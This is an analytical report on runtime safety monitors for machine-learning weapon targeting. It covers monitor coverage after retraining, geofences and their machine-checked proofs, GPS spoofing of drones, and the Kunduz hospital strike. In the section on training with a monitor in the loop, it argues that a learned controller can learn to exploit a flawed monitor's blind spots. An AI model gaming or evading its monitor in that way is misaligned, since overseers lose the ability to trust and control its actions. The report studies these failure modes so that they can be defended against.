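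Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect can happen. Their car was immature, and the five drivers came from one course of training. Even the stage 5 driver, without the monitor, crashed once every 1.8 to 3.4 km, depending on the traffic. They say the experiment doesn't show whether such reversals are common or rare in real vehicles, and they don't expect their numbers to carry over. No replication or contrary result appears to have come out by early December 2026.

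A single example rules out the shortcut as a general safety argument. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the driver and monitor together after every change to the driver. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines measures suited to this. "Safety gain" compares the monitored system with the same model running alone, and "residual hazard" compares it with an ideal model. Both describe a particular pairing of model and monitor, so engineers need to measure them again after retraining. Repeating the measurements is a heavy burden for a team that retrains its software every day, as the X-62A's did.

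### Coverage and perfection

This experiment is consistent with Littlewood and Rushby's bound. A monitor that misses a quarter of crashes is certainly imperfect, so its probability of imperfection is 1 and the bound on the system's crash rate is the driver's own crash rate. The system's measured rate was always well below that. But between stages 2 and 5 the bound fell from 0.69 to 0.51 crashes per km while the system's actual rate rose, so a drop in the bound doesn't mean that the system has become safer.

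Coverage depends on the mix of hazards, and therefore on the controller. However, a monitor that is perfect on its property catches every violation of that property by any controller. Retraining can change how often those violations occur, but the monitor will still catch all of them.

An argument for perfection must therefore cover more than the situations today's controller reaches. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal treatment of when people are justified in relying on an AI system, defines a guard as sound on a set of situations if it never accepts an unacceptable action in any of them. The set must include every situation the system can reach and may include all possible situations. If engineers prove soundness only for the situations the current controller can reach, retraining may take the system outside that set. A proof that covers every possible situation stays valid after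 retraining. The map check can have such a proof, because counting boundary crossings works for any aim point, however the software chose it.

A sound guard also has to allow for what it can't observe. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, it can accept an observation only if the action would be acceptable in every situation in the set that produces the same observation. A guard with poor sensors may therefore be sound only because it blocks many actions.

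Even a perfect monitor doesn't prevent the problem seen in the simulated car, because the remaining errors can shift from those that violate the monitored property (w1) to those that comply with it (w2). Suppose a weapon's targeting software makes ten wrong proposals in 10,000 engagements, four outside the permitted area and six inside. After retraining, it makes one outside and seven inside. Total errors fall from ten to eight, but a perfect map check now blocks one error instead of four, so wrong attacks rise from six to seven.

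Developers could easily cause such a shift by accident. Every correct veto identifies an error, which makes it a convenient training example. An attack on a family's truck inside the permitted area triggers no veto, so the developers may never learn that it was a mistake. In the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) expect retraining on inputs a monitor has flagged to improve safety in the long run. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using a monitor's alerts in training would reduce its coverage further. Both could happen, since fixing the flagged errors improves the model and leaves the monitor with less to catch. Whether the weapon becomes safer depends on the compliant errors, and the monitor's alerts contain no information about those.

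### Training with the monitor switched on

In the car experiment, the monitor had no part in training. Developers often use one during training, because reinforcement learning involves trying bad actions and a monitor can stop them from wrecking the equipment.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents in simulation to find out what this does to the controller. One task was to dock a spacecraft with another at low speed, while a monitor enforced a speed limit that tightened as the two came closer. Some agents received a small penalty whenever the monitor intervened. The researchers then tested the finished agents with the monitor on and off. These are the success rates for one training algorithm and one type of monitor, averaged over ten agents in each row:

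| Docking task | Penalty for interventions | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Some agents had become dependent on the monitor. This was partly a matter of chance, because agents with identical settings but different random starting values turned out differently. Hamilton and colleagues found that agents that received a penalty were less likely to become dependent. The most consistent performers had trained without a monitor and received a penalty for actually breaking the safety rules.

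Other experiments disagree about how much an agent learns from a monitor. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested agents in a game between two snakes. When the agents played without a monitor, those trained without one did better than those trained with one, even when the latter had lost 100 points for each blocked action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that agents trained with a monitor still did better than those trained without one after it was switched off, though they committed some safety violations. The monitor had helped them reach a rare reward early in training.

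In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) penalised agents each time the monitor intervened while the agents were learning balancing and hovering tasks. With one algorithm, the trained agents never triggered the monitor. In separate tests, removing the monitor still made performance worse.

An agent trained with a monitor may come to depend on it because the agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error to avoid danger. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as an advantage, since the agent can concentrate on its task, but the agent may then be unable to avoid danger alone. Targeting software trained behind a map check might learn very little about boundaries, and would then propose many attacks outside the permitted area if someone loaded the wrong map.

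This kind of dependence makes the complex channel less reliable, but it doesn't invalidate the product pA × pB. Engineers can test the controller with the monitor disconnected and use the higher failure rate they find.

### When training finds the monitor's flaw

A more serious problem arises if the monitor is flawed during training. The following argument is original to this report, and the experiments above did not test it.

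*A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework Combining Machine Learning* (2022) describes a learned controller that trains to choose actions that don't activate the safety controller. This trains it to be safe only if the safety controller activates whenever it should. Suppose that a map check wrongly accepts aim points just beyond one corner of the permitted area, and that the simulator rewards every hit and penalises every veto. Attacks there earn a reward and no penalty, so over many thousands of trials training will tend to make them more common, even if the software has no representation of the flaw. An intervention rate of zero could therefore mean either that the controller had become safe or that the monitor was failing to detect its unsafe actions.

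In the derivation of the bound, the independence step assumes that a fault in the monitor says nothing about whether the complex channel will fail today. With the monitor in the training loop, the fault may be the reason why the complex channel fails. Let q1 be the complex channel's failure probability if the monitor is imperfect and q0 its failure probability if the monitor is perfect. Then

pA = (1 − pB) × q0 + pB × q1,

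and the valid bound is

P(system fails) ≤ q1 × pB.

This equals pA × pB only if q1 and q0 are the same. Suppose that pB is 10^-3 and q0 is 10^-4, but that training against a flawed monitor raises the failure probability to q1 = 10^-2. Then pA is about 1.1 × 10^-4, and pA × pB is about 1.1 × 10^-7. The correct bound is 10^-5, roughly 90 times higher. In the worst case, q1 is 1 and the bound is pB alone, however reliable the complex channel appears.

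Littlewood and Rushby had a conventionally engineered complex channel in mind. Training in the loop adds a source of dependence that they did not consider.

Testing the finished controller with the monitor disconnected helps, because failures in the monitor's blind spot then count towards pA. But the assessor must also reconsider pB, because a surprisingly high rate of violations that the monitor would have accepted is evidence that the monitor is flawed.

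Developers would do better to keep the deployed monitor out of training. They could penalise violations using the simulator's record of what happened, much as Hamilton and colleagues did with their most consistent agents. If training needs a monitor for protection, a separate team could build a different one for use in the field. The controller might still learn to exploit the training monitor's faults, but it could not learn the deployed monitor's faults, except any that the two share.

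Field data can let the monitor's decisions influence training again. If developers retrain a weapon on its past missions, treating vetoed attacks as errors and completed ones as successes, they train it to imitate any attack the monitor wrongly allowed.

### Monitors that are themselves learned

Catching the compliant errors would probably take a second learned model. Researchers have built many monitors to detect when an image classifier is wrong, with mixed results.

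*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three such monitors on 79 datasets. One examined the incoming image, another the activity inside the classifier, and the third the classifier's output. The datasets combined ordinary pictures of traffic signs, animals and vehicles with unfamiliar ones, such as new kinds of object, images altered to look snowy or foggy, and images doctored to fool the classifier. The researchers scored each monitor from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right).

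They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than random guessing, although the results varied widely. The monitor that examined the incoming image scored 0.81 on German traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 on the same signs in fog. On ordinary images of these signs, the classifier alone scored 0.96, and adding a monitor reduced this to between 0.50 and 0.64. These monitors would have caused many needless interventions.

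That benchmark is old, and it used a classifier with only about 100,000 adjustable values. The 2025 survey by Ferreira and colleagues covers many newer methods but still finds conflicting results and no basis for a definite conclusion about how well they work. It also argues that much of the research has the wrong aim, because many monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data, yet a model can be right about an unusual image and wrong about a familiar one.

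Some newer tests have gone better. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) used written rules about the confidence and consistency of a vision model's detections, and caught 29 of 31 failures (94 per cent) that the model had not signalled. With only 31 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 80 per cent. Because this rate measures coverage, it may also change when developers retrain the vision model.

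Designers can limit how much of the monitor is learned. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) puts machine learning in a monitor's sensor but keeps it out of the guards that act on the sensor's output, because learned guards might be impossible to verify. This makes the guards easier to check, but a correct guard can still act on a wrong identification from the sensor.

A simple sensor can sometimes check a learned model without any further learning. For example, lidar can show whether a solid object is present where a vision model has reported open road. Ferreira and colleagues find this approach powerful for tasks that involve shape and position, but not for purely semantic tasks such as classification. Lidar could confirm that a truck is at a weapon's aim point, but not whose truck it is.

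A monitor that checks confidence scores may also overlook people near the target. *TRIM* (2026), a study of monitors for lidar-based object detection, points out that when a detector misses an object, it may produce no candidate detection, so there is no confidence score to check. A targeting model could correctly identify a military truck with high confidence and give no sign that it had missed the child standing beside it.

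## Geofences that hold a weapon to its engagement area

A geofence is a boundary on a digital map, together with the software that keeps a vehicle on the right side of it. Some civil drones already have one to keep them out of prohibited airspace. A weapon could use one to stay in its engagement area, the region (and often the time window) in which its commander allows it to attack. Its navigation system can show where an aim point is, though not whose truck is there. Researchers at NASA have checked much of the necessary mathematics by machine, so a geofence is probably a targeting system's best candidate for a perfect monitor.

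### How a geofence decides

A commander's staff can draw most engagement areas as polygons, which are closed shapes with straight sides. The software must then test whether a point lies inside. The map check described earlier counts how often a line from the point crosses the boundary. NASA's *PolyCARP*, an open-source library for geofences, instead uses the winding number, the number of times someone walking once round the boundary would circle the point.

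*Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, by Moscato, Titolo and colleagues, describes how a program can use only simple arithmetic to determine whether a point is inside a polygon. The program draws two axes through the point, dividing the map into four quadrants, and goes round the polygon one side at a time. A side that stays within one quadrant scores 0. A side that ends in the next quadrant scores +1 if it runs anticlockwise and −1 if it runs clockwise. A side that ends in the opposite quadrant scores +2 or −2, depending on its direction, which a short formula gives. If the scores add up to 0, the point is outside. For a square with one corner in each quadrant, the four sides score 1 each, so the total is 4 and the point is inside.

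A moving vehicle also needs a margin, because a drone one metre inside the boundary may be about to cross it. In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe a NASA geofence for small drones that uses three boundaries. The drone must never cross the hard boundary. The terminate boundary lies inside it by ε, the farthest the drone could travel after an emergency shutdown. The warning boundary lies further in, at a distance that depends on ε and a factor the operator chooses. Both margins grow as the drone speeds up.

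When the drone reaches the warning boundary, Safeguard alerts the autopilot, which can still turn the drone back. If the drone reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard treats the autopilot as failed and uses a separate connection to cut the motors, open a parachute or force a landing. The design is a simplex architecture with a crude backup. Safeguard runs independently of the autopilot and tests every position with both the crossing count and the winding number.

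In one series of test flights, an eight-rotor drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangular area, and Safeguard detected every crossing and gave no false alarms. In another test, a simulated autopilot fault made the drone ignore the warning and fly on towards a no-fly zone, and Safeguard forced it to land before it got there. A geofence has also contained the X-62A, a much faster aircraft. In the flights described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, the pilot flew straight at a geofence until the system banked the jet and turned it parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll the jet across the boundary but could not.

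### What NASA has proved

Flight tests can't establish that the code is perfect, so NASA researchers have also tried to prove that it is correct. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, which causes small rounding errors in the arithmetic. Moscato and colleagues found a point at the edge of a polygon that exact arithmetic places outside and ordinary code places inside. Rounding can also give one side of the polygon the wrong score when the point is far from the boundary. Researchers had conjectured that these errors cancel out in the total, but nobody had proved it.

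Moscato and colleagues therefore changed the program's tests. The original checks whether a number x is at least 0. The new version checks whether x is at least e or below −e, where e is a proven upper limit on the rounding error. If x lies between the two, the program returns a warning instead of an answer. They proved by machine that any answer the program does give is the same one exact arithmetic would give. For coordinates between −1,000 and 1,000 metres, e is about 4 × 10^-12 metres, less than the width of an atom. Warnings should be very rare as a result, and a weapon could treat each one as a veto.

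This proof connects the code to the winding-number method, but it leaves open whether the method always identifies the inside of a polygon. The only machine-checked result on that question is that the method agrees with another point-in-polygon algorithm. Moscato and colleagues call a more fundamental proof a hard problem, because it may require formal proofs of basic facts about closed curves. Two well-known methods are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, so this gap adds little to the probability of imperfection. The proof also assumes that the boundary never crosses itself, which someone would have to check for every engagement area before launch.

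The Earth is curved, so the path of a "straight" side between two corners of a geofence depends on the projection the software uses to flatten the Earth into a map. *Map Projection Induced Variations in Locations of Polygon Geofence Edges* (Neeley and Narkawicz, 2017) studies the projection that Safeguard uses. It proves that when the corners are within one nautical mile of the projection's centre, a straight side on the flat map lies within a tenth of a millimetre of the shortest path over a spherical Earth. The gap doesn't matter for an engagement area a few kilometres wide, but a rough calculation suggests that it grows with the cube of the distance from the centre and reaches about five metres when the corners are 100 km away.

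No proof can establish that the geofence's corners are the ones the commander meant. Young and colleagues borrow the standards used for airline navigation databases, which require evidence that the data are accurate, complete and up to date, and that nobody has corrupted them since they left their source. A military staff could follow the same procedures, but an engagement area can go out of date much faster than an airport map, for instance when friendly troops advance ahead of schedule.

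In one example, Slagel and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that a fixed-wing aircraft with an untrusted controller stays inside a circular airspace, even though its position is checked only at intervals. The untrusted controller can fly the aircraft freely within an inner circle. In the ring around that circle, a trusted controller takes over and steers back towards the centre. The ring must be at least d + 2R wide, where d is the distance the aircraft can fly between two position checks and R is its largest turning radius. Like their other proofs, this one assumes regular checks and correct position readings. It also assumes a maximum speed and does not model wind.

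### A munition at 30 metres a second

The following invented example shows how large the margin has to be. A loitering munition flies at 30 metres a second and can bank at 30 degrees. Its turning radius is

R = v² / (g × tan 30°) = 900 / (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 159 metres.

A munition flying straight at the boundary has to make a quarter turn before it stops getting closer, which carries it 159 metres towards the boundary. If the system takes one second to react, the munition covers another 30 metres. A possible position error of 20 metres brings the total to 209 metres.

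| Allowance | Distance needed before the boundary |
|---|---|
| Quarter turn only | 159 m |
| With a one-second delay | 189 m |
| With the delay and 20 m of position error | 209 m |
| The same, with a 10 m/s wind towards the boundary | 311 m |
| No wind, but 2 km of position error | 2,189 m |

Wind makes a large difference because it carries the munition towards the boundary throughout the turn. Young and colleagues also identify wind as a problem for Safeguard's margins. They were considering whether to plan for the worst forecast wind and forbid take-off above a set wind speed.

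The width of the margin also depends on which way the munition turns. If it approaches at an angle θ to the boundary, it needs a distance of R(1 − cos θ) to turn away by the shorter route and R(1 + cos θ) by the longer one, which can be almost 2R. The aircraft in Slagel and colleagues' proof always turns anticlockwise, so it sometimes has to take the longer route, and the ring has to be wide enough for that. A backup that chose the better direction could use a narrower margin, but engineers would also have to verify that choice.

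In an engagement area four kilometres square, a 209-metre margin puts about 20 per cent of the area off limits for normal flight. An attack does not need this margin, because a munition that dives at a target 100 metres inside the boundary reaches the ground before it can leave the area. For attacks, the monitor has to check the aim point and allow for errors in the munition's position, in the camera's measurement of the target's location, and in the final dive.

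The safe state is also harder to design for a winged munition than for a small multi-rotor drone. If the drone loses power at a height of 300 metres while flying at 30 metres a second, it lands within about 235 metres horizontally. A winged munition that can glide ten metres for every metre of height could travel three kilometres from the same height, and might cross the boundary with its warhead. Its designers would need another way to end the flight, such as locking the controls so that it spirals down. They would also have to keep the fuze from arming and accept that the wreckage will land somewhere inside the area.

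### Two kilometres of false position

Most drones find their position from satellite signals, which are weak by the time they reach the ground. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) distinguishes two ways to interfere with these signals. Jamming drowns them in noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing sends stronger counterfeit signals, which the receiver accepts as real.

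Jamming is easier for a geofence to handle than spoofing, because software can detect the loss of position and hold fire. Suppose the munition in the example is 1.5 km beyond the eastern edge of its engagement area, but spoofed signals shift its reported position 2 km west. The geofence calculates that the munition is 500 metres inside the boundary, more than the 209 metres it needs. The camera finds a military truck nearby. The munition calculates the truck's coordinates by adding the truck's measured offset to its own reported position, so the aim point is also 2 km too far west. It passes the check, and the munition attacks a truck well outside the permitted area.

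The software has met its specification, and the targeting model may have identified the truck correctly. Such attacks count toward M, the term for shared causes in the formula for the risk of a wrong engagement. The earlier example set M at one in a million. If spoofing affected one mission in 50, and a tenth of those missions ended in an attack outside the area, M would be one in 500, twice the targeting software's error rate in the same example.

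Widening the margin doesn't solve this. Allowing for a 2 km error takes a margin of 2,189 metres on every side, which would cover the whole of a square four kilometres across, since no point in it is more than 2,000 metres from the boundary.

### Diverted drones in northern Europe

In spring 2026, Ukraine was launching drones at oil refineries in the St Petersburg region almost daily, and some ended up in other countries. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) lists the most notable cases. On 25 March, one hit the chimney of a power plant at Auvere in Estonia. OSW's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research institute, suggests it may have been aimed at the Russian port of Ust-Luga. On 29 March, two drones came down in Finland. On 7 May, another struck an empty oil tank at Rezekne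 in Latvia, nearly 50 km from the Russian border. Latvia's defence minister and prime minister both resigned in the political crisis that followed.

Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones that entered Latvia. Livingstone reports that Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025, and that they have a reach of 450 km. The interference continued into the autumn, according to Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026).

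The governments that gave these explanations had reasons to blame Russia, and the public accounts don't establish whether each drone was jammed, spoofed or faulty. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes that relatively few of the hundreds of drones Ukraine launched strayed. But a drone that hit Rezekne was tens of kilometres outside any area Ukraine meant to attack. If spoofing was the cause, a geofence that used the same satellite signals would probably not have stopped it. These drones were heading for fixed sites, but one that used a learned model to search for vehicles might have found some in Latvia.

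Ukraine uses the same methods in defence. *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (reproduced by RNTF, 2026) describes a system near Kyiv that makes satellite receivers report that they are in Lima. Software can easily reject an error of that size, because no drone could fly 12,000 km in a second. A continuous false track is harder to reject. TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026) reports an exercise in which testers fed a helicopter's receiver false positions along a course out to sea for 40 minutes.

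RNTF adds that Ukraine interferes with satellite navigation only some of the time, because daily life also depends on it. Successful test flights when there is no interference would therefore be poor evidence of how a geofence performs when there is.

### Finding a position without satellites

The usual alternative is inertial navigation, which measures the munition's accelerations and turns and adds them up from launch. It uses no outside signal that an enemy could counterfeit, but its errors accumulate. A constant error *a* in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*at*² after time *t*. If *a* is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the position error is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. More accurate instruments drift less but cost more, and Young and colleagues note that small drones usually carry lower-grade ones.

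A monitor can still check the satellite position against an estimate from cheap instruments and hold fire if the two differ by more than the expected drift. This check adds only a few lines of code and catches sudden jumps in the reported position. But after ten minutes it has to tolerate a difference of about 1.8 km, so a spoofer who moves the reported position slowly enough can stay within the limit.

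Ground transmitters can provide a second radio position fix in addition to satellite navigation. Safeguard's developers used a local network of them, which is practical on a test range but much less practical over enemy territory. RNTF, which campaigns for backups to satellite navigation, favours long-range ground signals and cites a Stanford professor who considers them exceptionally hard to jam or spoof. It has heard that both sides in Ukraine use Russia's network, Chayka, for some purposes, which would make Ukraine dependent on transmitters that Russia can switch off.

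Visual navigation compares camera images with stored pictures of the ground. This would be hard for an enemy to fake from a distance, but cloud, snow, open water and heavily shelled ground can all defeat it. Image-matching software is also far larger than a polygon test and may be a learned model, so no one can plausibly claim that it is perfect.

Designers can limit the harm from faults in the visual software by requiring both the satellite position and the visual position estimate to lie inside the engagement area before an attack may proceed. As long as the satellite position is true, a fault in the visual software can then block an attack but cannot permit one outside the area. When spoofing makes the satellite position false, only the visual software can prevent such an attack, and it will sometimes fail. The strong argument for a simple monitor therefore applies only under normal conditions.

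A time limit is much easier to protect than an area limit. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than a tenth of a second in an hour, so the monitor can count from launch and ignore satellite time, which a spoofer could also falsify. The time limit also sets a rough limit on distance. A munition that flies at 30 metres a second and must end its flight after 20 minutes can't get more than 36 km from its launcher in still air, even if its receiver gives a false position. That might keep the munition out of a neighbouring country, though the limit is too loose to keep it out of a nearby village.

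### Limits on fielded munitions

Current loitering munitions often leave the decision to abort an attack to an operator. The Switchblade 300, a small munition made by the American company AeroVironment, can fly for about 15 minutes in its original version and has a range of about 10 km. Its operator watches live video and can call off an attack even after the dive has begun. The Harop, a larger Israeli munition that can loiter for hours, also lets its operator abort an attack. Battery or fuel capacity limits how long each munition can fly, but aborting an attack requires the operator to notice the mistake and the radio link to work. An enemy who is interfering with satellite signals may well be jamming the radio link too.

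Sometimes procedure alone sets the area limit. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 counts homing munitions that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that maximises the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. Such a munition might have no geofence. Crews would then rely on their knowledge of what is in the area, which is only as accurate as their latest information.

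### What the rules require

The Directive comes close to requiring a geofence for autonomous weapons. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intends must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". Senior officials have to verify that the design meets this requirement before formal development begins.

The Directive doesn't say how a weapon must meet the requirement on time and area. A separate verified monitor would satisfy it, and so might a few lines of code inside the targeting software, if the tests gave "sufficient confidence". The Directive sets no figure for that confidence and no limit on the size of the area, so a commander who intends to cover an entire province could comply. Certain defensive weapons that an operator supervises are exempt from the senior review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review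 when there is an urgent military need, but the requirement on time and area still applies in both cases.

The 2023 text presumably still applies, because the update the White House ordered does not appear to have come out. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that, under the Directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the published text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" and allows a weapon to attack without further intervention by an operator. In that case, the limits on area and time are among the few controls that still apply after launch.

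Congress may add to them. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. Under its provisions, autonomous weapons would need:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or terminate
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- monitoring data for the people in control
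- records of how the weapon selected its targets

This fail-safe depends on manual control, so it can't help once a munition has lost its radio link, whereas a geofence can still stop the munition from firing. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses. If the repository recorded every veto and every attack outside the permitted area, engineers could start to measure M instead of guessing it. The bill would give much of the responsibility for checking these weapons to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

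The House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. Liang considered the Senate provisions' path through Congress uncertain.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked governments for binding international rules on autonomous weapons. It wants to ban those that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For the rest, it proposes limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It would also allow their use only where there are no civilians, and require supervision by people who can intervene and switch them off in time. A geofence with a clock could enforce the limits on area and duration, but it can't detect whether civilians are present.

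Governments have discussed similar limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In 2023, the treaty's expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the duration, geographical scope and scale of an autonomous weapon's operation. Draft texts from the next two years had similar wording. These were recommendations, and many governments hoped that the treaty's review conference in November 2026 would open negotiations on a binding agreement.

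The UN arms conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour, but all 128 parties have to agree, and the talks broke down on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, attributes the failure to Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names the United States. The conference instead asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations. No treaty on autonomous weapons therefore requires a geofence, although the general law of war still applies to every attack.

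### Attacks that a flawless geofence permits

If the satellite signals are genuine, the staff have drawn the right area and the code contains no faults, the munition will attack only inside the permitted area and during the permitted time, but it may still attack the wrong people.

The chance that a munition proposes an attack on a civilian truck depends partly on the size of its engagement area. A square area four kilometres on each side, with ten civilian trucks per square kilometre, contains 160 of them. If the munition examines them all and its targeting model mistakes one civilian truck in 1,000 for a military one, it has about a 15 per cent chance of proposing at least one such attack. In an area of one square kilometre, with ten trucks, the chance is about 1 per cent. A reliable geofence lets a commander reduce this risk by drawing a smaller area.

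A small area can still fill with civilians after the staff have drawn it, for instance when families fleeing a battle take the road through it. Designers could add no-attack zones inside the area. Safeguard can handle many such zones at once, and lists of protected sites could supply some of them. But these zones cover fixed places, so they would not move with families travelling along the road.

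Friendly troops are slightly easier to protect. Each vehicle could broadcast its position, and the geofence could exclude a circle around it. But an enemy could detect or jam the broadcasts, and a patrol whose transmitter had failed would have no protection. Nor would civilians, who carry no such transmitters.

Soldiers inside the engagement area can surrender without moving. Attacking them then becomes illegal, but the geofence still allows the munition to attack because their coordinates haven't changed and the time window is still open.

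## The Kunduz hospital strike and the no-strike list

A geofence defines the area where a weapon may attack. Armed forces also keep no-strike lists of places that nobody may attack, such as hospitals and schools, and a weapon could check its aim point against one of these lists. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz that was on a no-strike list. A headquarters with access to the list received the target's coordinates a minute before the gunship fired, but nobody there noticed that they matched the hospital's.

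### How staff build and use the list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American procedure. It came out two months after the Kunduz strike and replaced a 2012 version. The procedure divides protected facilities into two categories. The more sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams that could flood civilian areas. The other includes homes, markets, power stations and food stores.

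Each regional military command maintains the list for its own part of the world. Its analysts can start by searching a national intelligence database for codes that describe each facility's use (a hospital's code is 43410). They then add sites that allies, aid organisations and other agencies report. An entry gives the site's name, code and coordinates, and analysts should also record the corners of its outline. They have to locate a protected site as accurately as they would a target.

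Staff must check every target against the latest list before an attack, including targets that come up during a mission. A computer could do the same check with very little code. Let d be the distance from the aim point to the nearest listed outline, e the largest likely error in the aim point's position, and r the distance at which the weapon can do serious damage. The monitor blocks the attack if

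d ≤ e + r.

The geometry is much the same as for a geofence, so engineers could make about as strong a case that the program has no faults. But the program can protect a hospital only if the hospital is on the list, the list is loaded on the weapon and the aim point's coordinates are accurate.

### The gunship's route to the wrong building

The hospital was a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). The Taliban took most of Kunduz on 28 September 2015, and the next day MSF sent the hospital's coordinates to several American and NATO recipients. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the coordinates were correct and the hospital was properly entered in the no-strike database.

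General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, described the attack in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (Campbell, 2015). Afghan special forces believed the Taliban held a former intelligence headquarters about 400 metres from the hospital. They planned to clear it and asked their American partners for air support. The aircraft was an AC-130, a large gunship that circles a target and fires from its side.

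The gunship took off 69 minutes early because troops elsewhere had reported that they were under fire. The crew therefore left without the usual briefing or the no-strike data, which would have shown them where the hospital was. The troops turned out not to need the gunship, and commanders sent it to Kunduz instead. During the flight, an electronic fault left it unable to send video or exchange electronic messages.

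Near Kunduz, the crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles away. The American controller on the ground gave them the correct coordinates for the intelligence headquarters, but the aircraft's sensors were less accurate at that distance and placed the coordinates in an open field more than 300 metres from the headquarters. The crew looked for the nearest large building and found the hospital, which roughly matched the description they had received.

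When the gunship returned to its normal orbit, its targeting system pointed to the right building, but by then the crew were relying on the physical description and did not go back to the coordinates. They saw no hostile activity at the hospital. The American commander on the ground, who could see neither building, asked them to attack.

A minute before firing, the crew told their headquarters at Bagram Airfield that they were about to engage and gave the hospital's coordinates. Campbell reports that the headquarters knew the hospital's location and had access to the no-strike list, but did not realise that the two sets of coordinates matched. The lack of video and a belief that the ground force needed immediate protection made the match harder to notice. The investigation also criticised the lack of a single system for checking proposed targets against the list.

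The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF reached an American officer at Bagram by about 2:20, but commanders didn't understand what was happening until 2:37.

### Where the American and MSF accounts differ

The American investigation put the length of the attack at about 29 minutes. MSF's review put it at about an hour, according to *Afghan hospital attack* (2015), a news report on the review. The American accounts also differ slightly from each other. Campbell said the gunship had already stopped firing when commanders recognised the mistake, while U.S. Central Command later wrote that the ground commander recognised it and halted the attack at about 2:38. emptywheel's *New Problems with DOD's Médecins Sans Frontières Story*, a blog post, questions how the military could be so sure of its timeline after so much equipment had failed.

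The investigators counted at least 30 people killed and 37 injured. Doctors Without Borders (MSF) later raised the death toll to 42, including 14 of its own staff. Central Command acknowledges the higher figure but says nobody has independently verified it.

MSF pointed out how precisely the attack hit the main hospital building, but this does not show whether the Americans knew it was a hospital, because a crew that had mistaken it for the Taliban's building would have aimed just as carefully. In the foreword to its review, which appears in Progress Pond's *MSF Releases Internal Review of Kunduz Hospital Attack*, MSF says that there were 105 patients in the hospital, no armed combatants in the compound and no fighting in the immediate area. Some patients were wounded fighters from both sides, but treating them does not make a hospital a military target.

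MSF called the attack a war crime. The American military concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but that this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. The Intercept (2016) notes that this view conflicts with some interpretations of international law. MSF wanted an international fact-finding commission to investigate, but the American and Afghan governments had not consented by November 2015 (MSF, 2015).

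These disputes have little effect on the case for a monitor, because MSF had supplied the correct coordinates four days before the attack and a check against the no-strike list could have used them.

### Whether an automatic veto would have stopped the attack

An automatic veto would very probably have stopped the attack if it had compared the list with the place where the crew were actually aiming. The same program would have been useless if someone had given it either of the other two positions involved that night:

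| Position given to the monitor | What was there | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates from the ground controller | Intelligence headquarters, the intended target | Attack allowed |
| Position indicated by the aircraft's degraded sensors | Open field | Attack allowed |
| Building the crew were aiming at | MSF hospital | Attack blocked |

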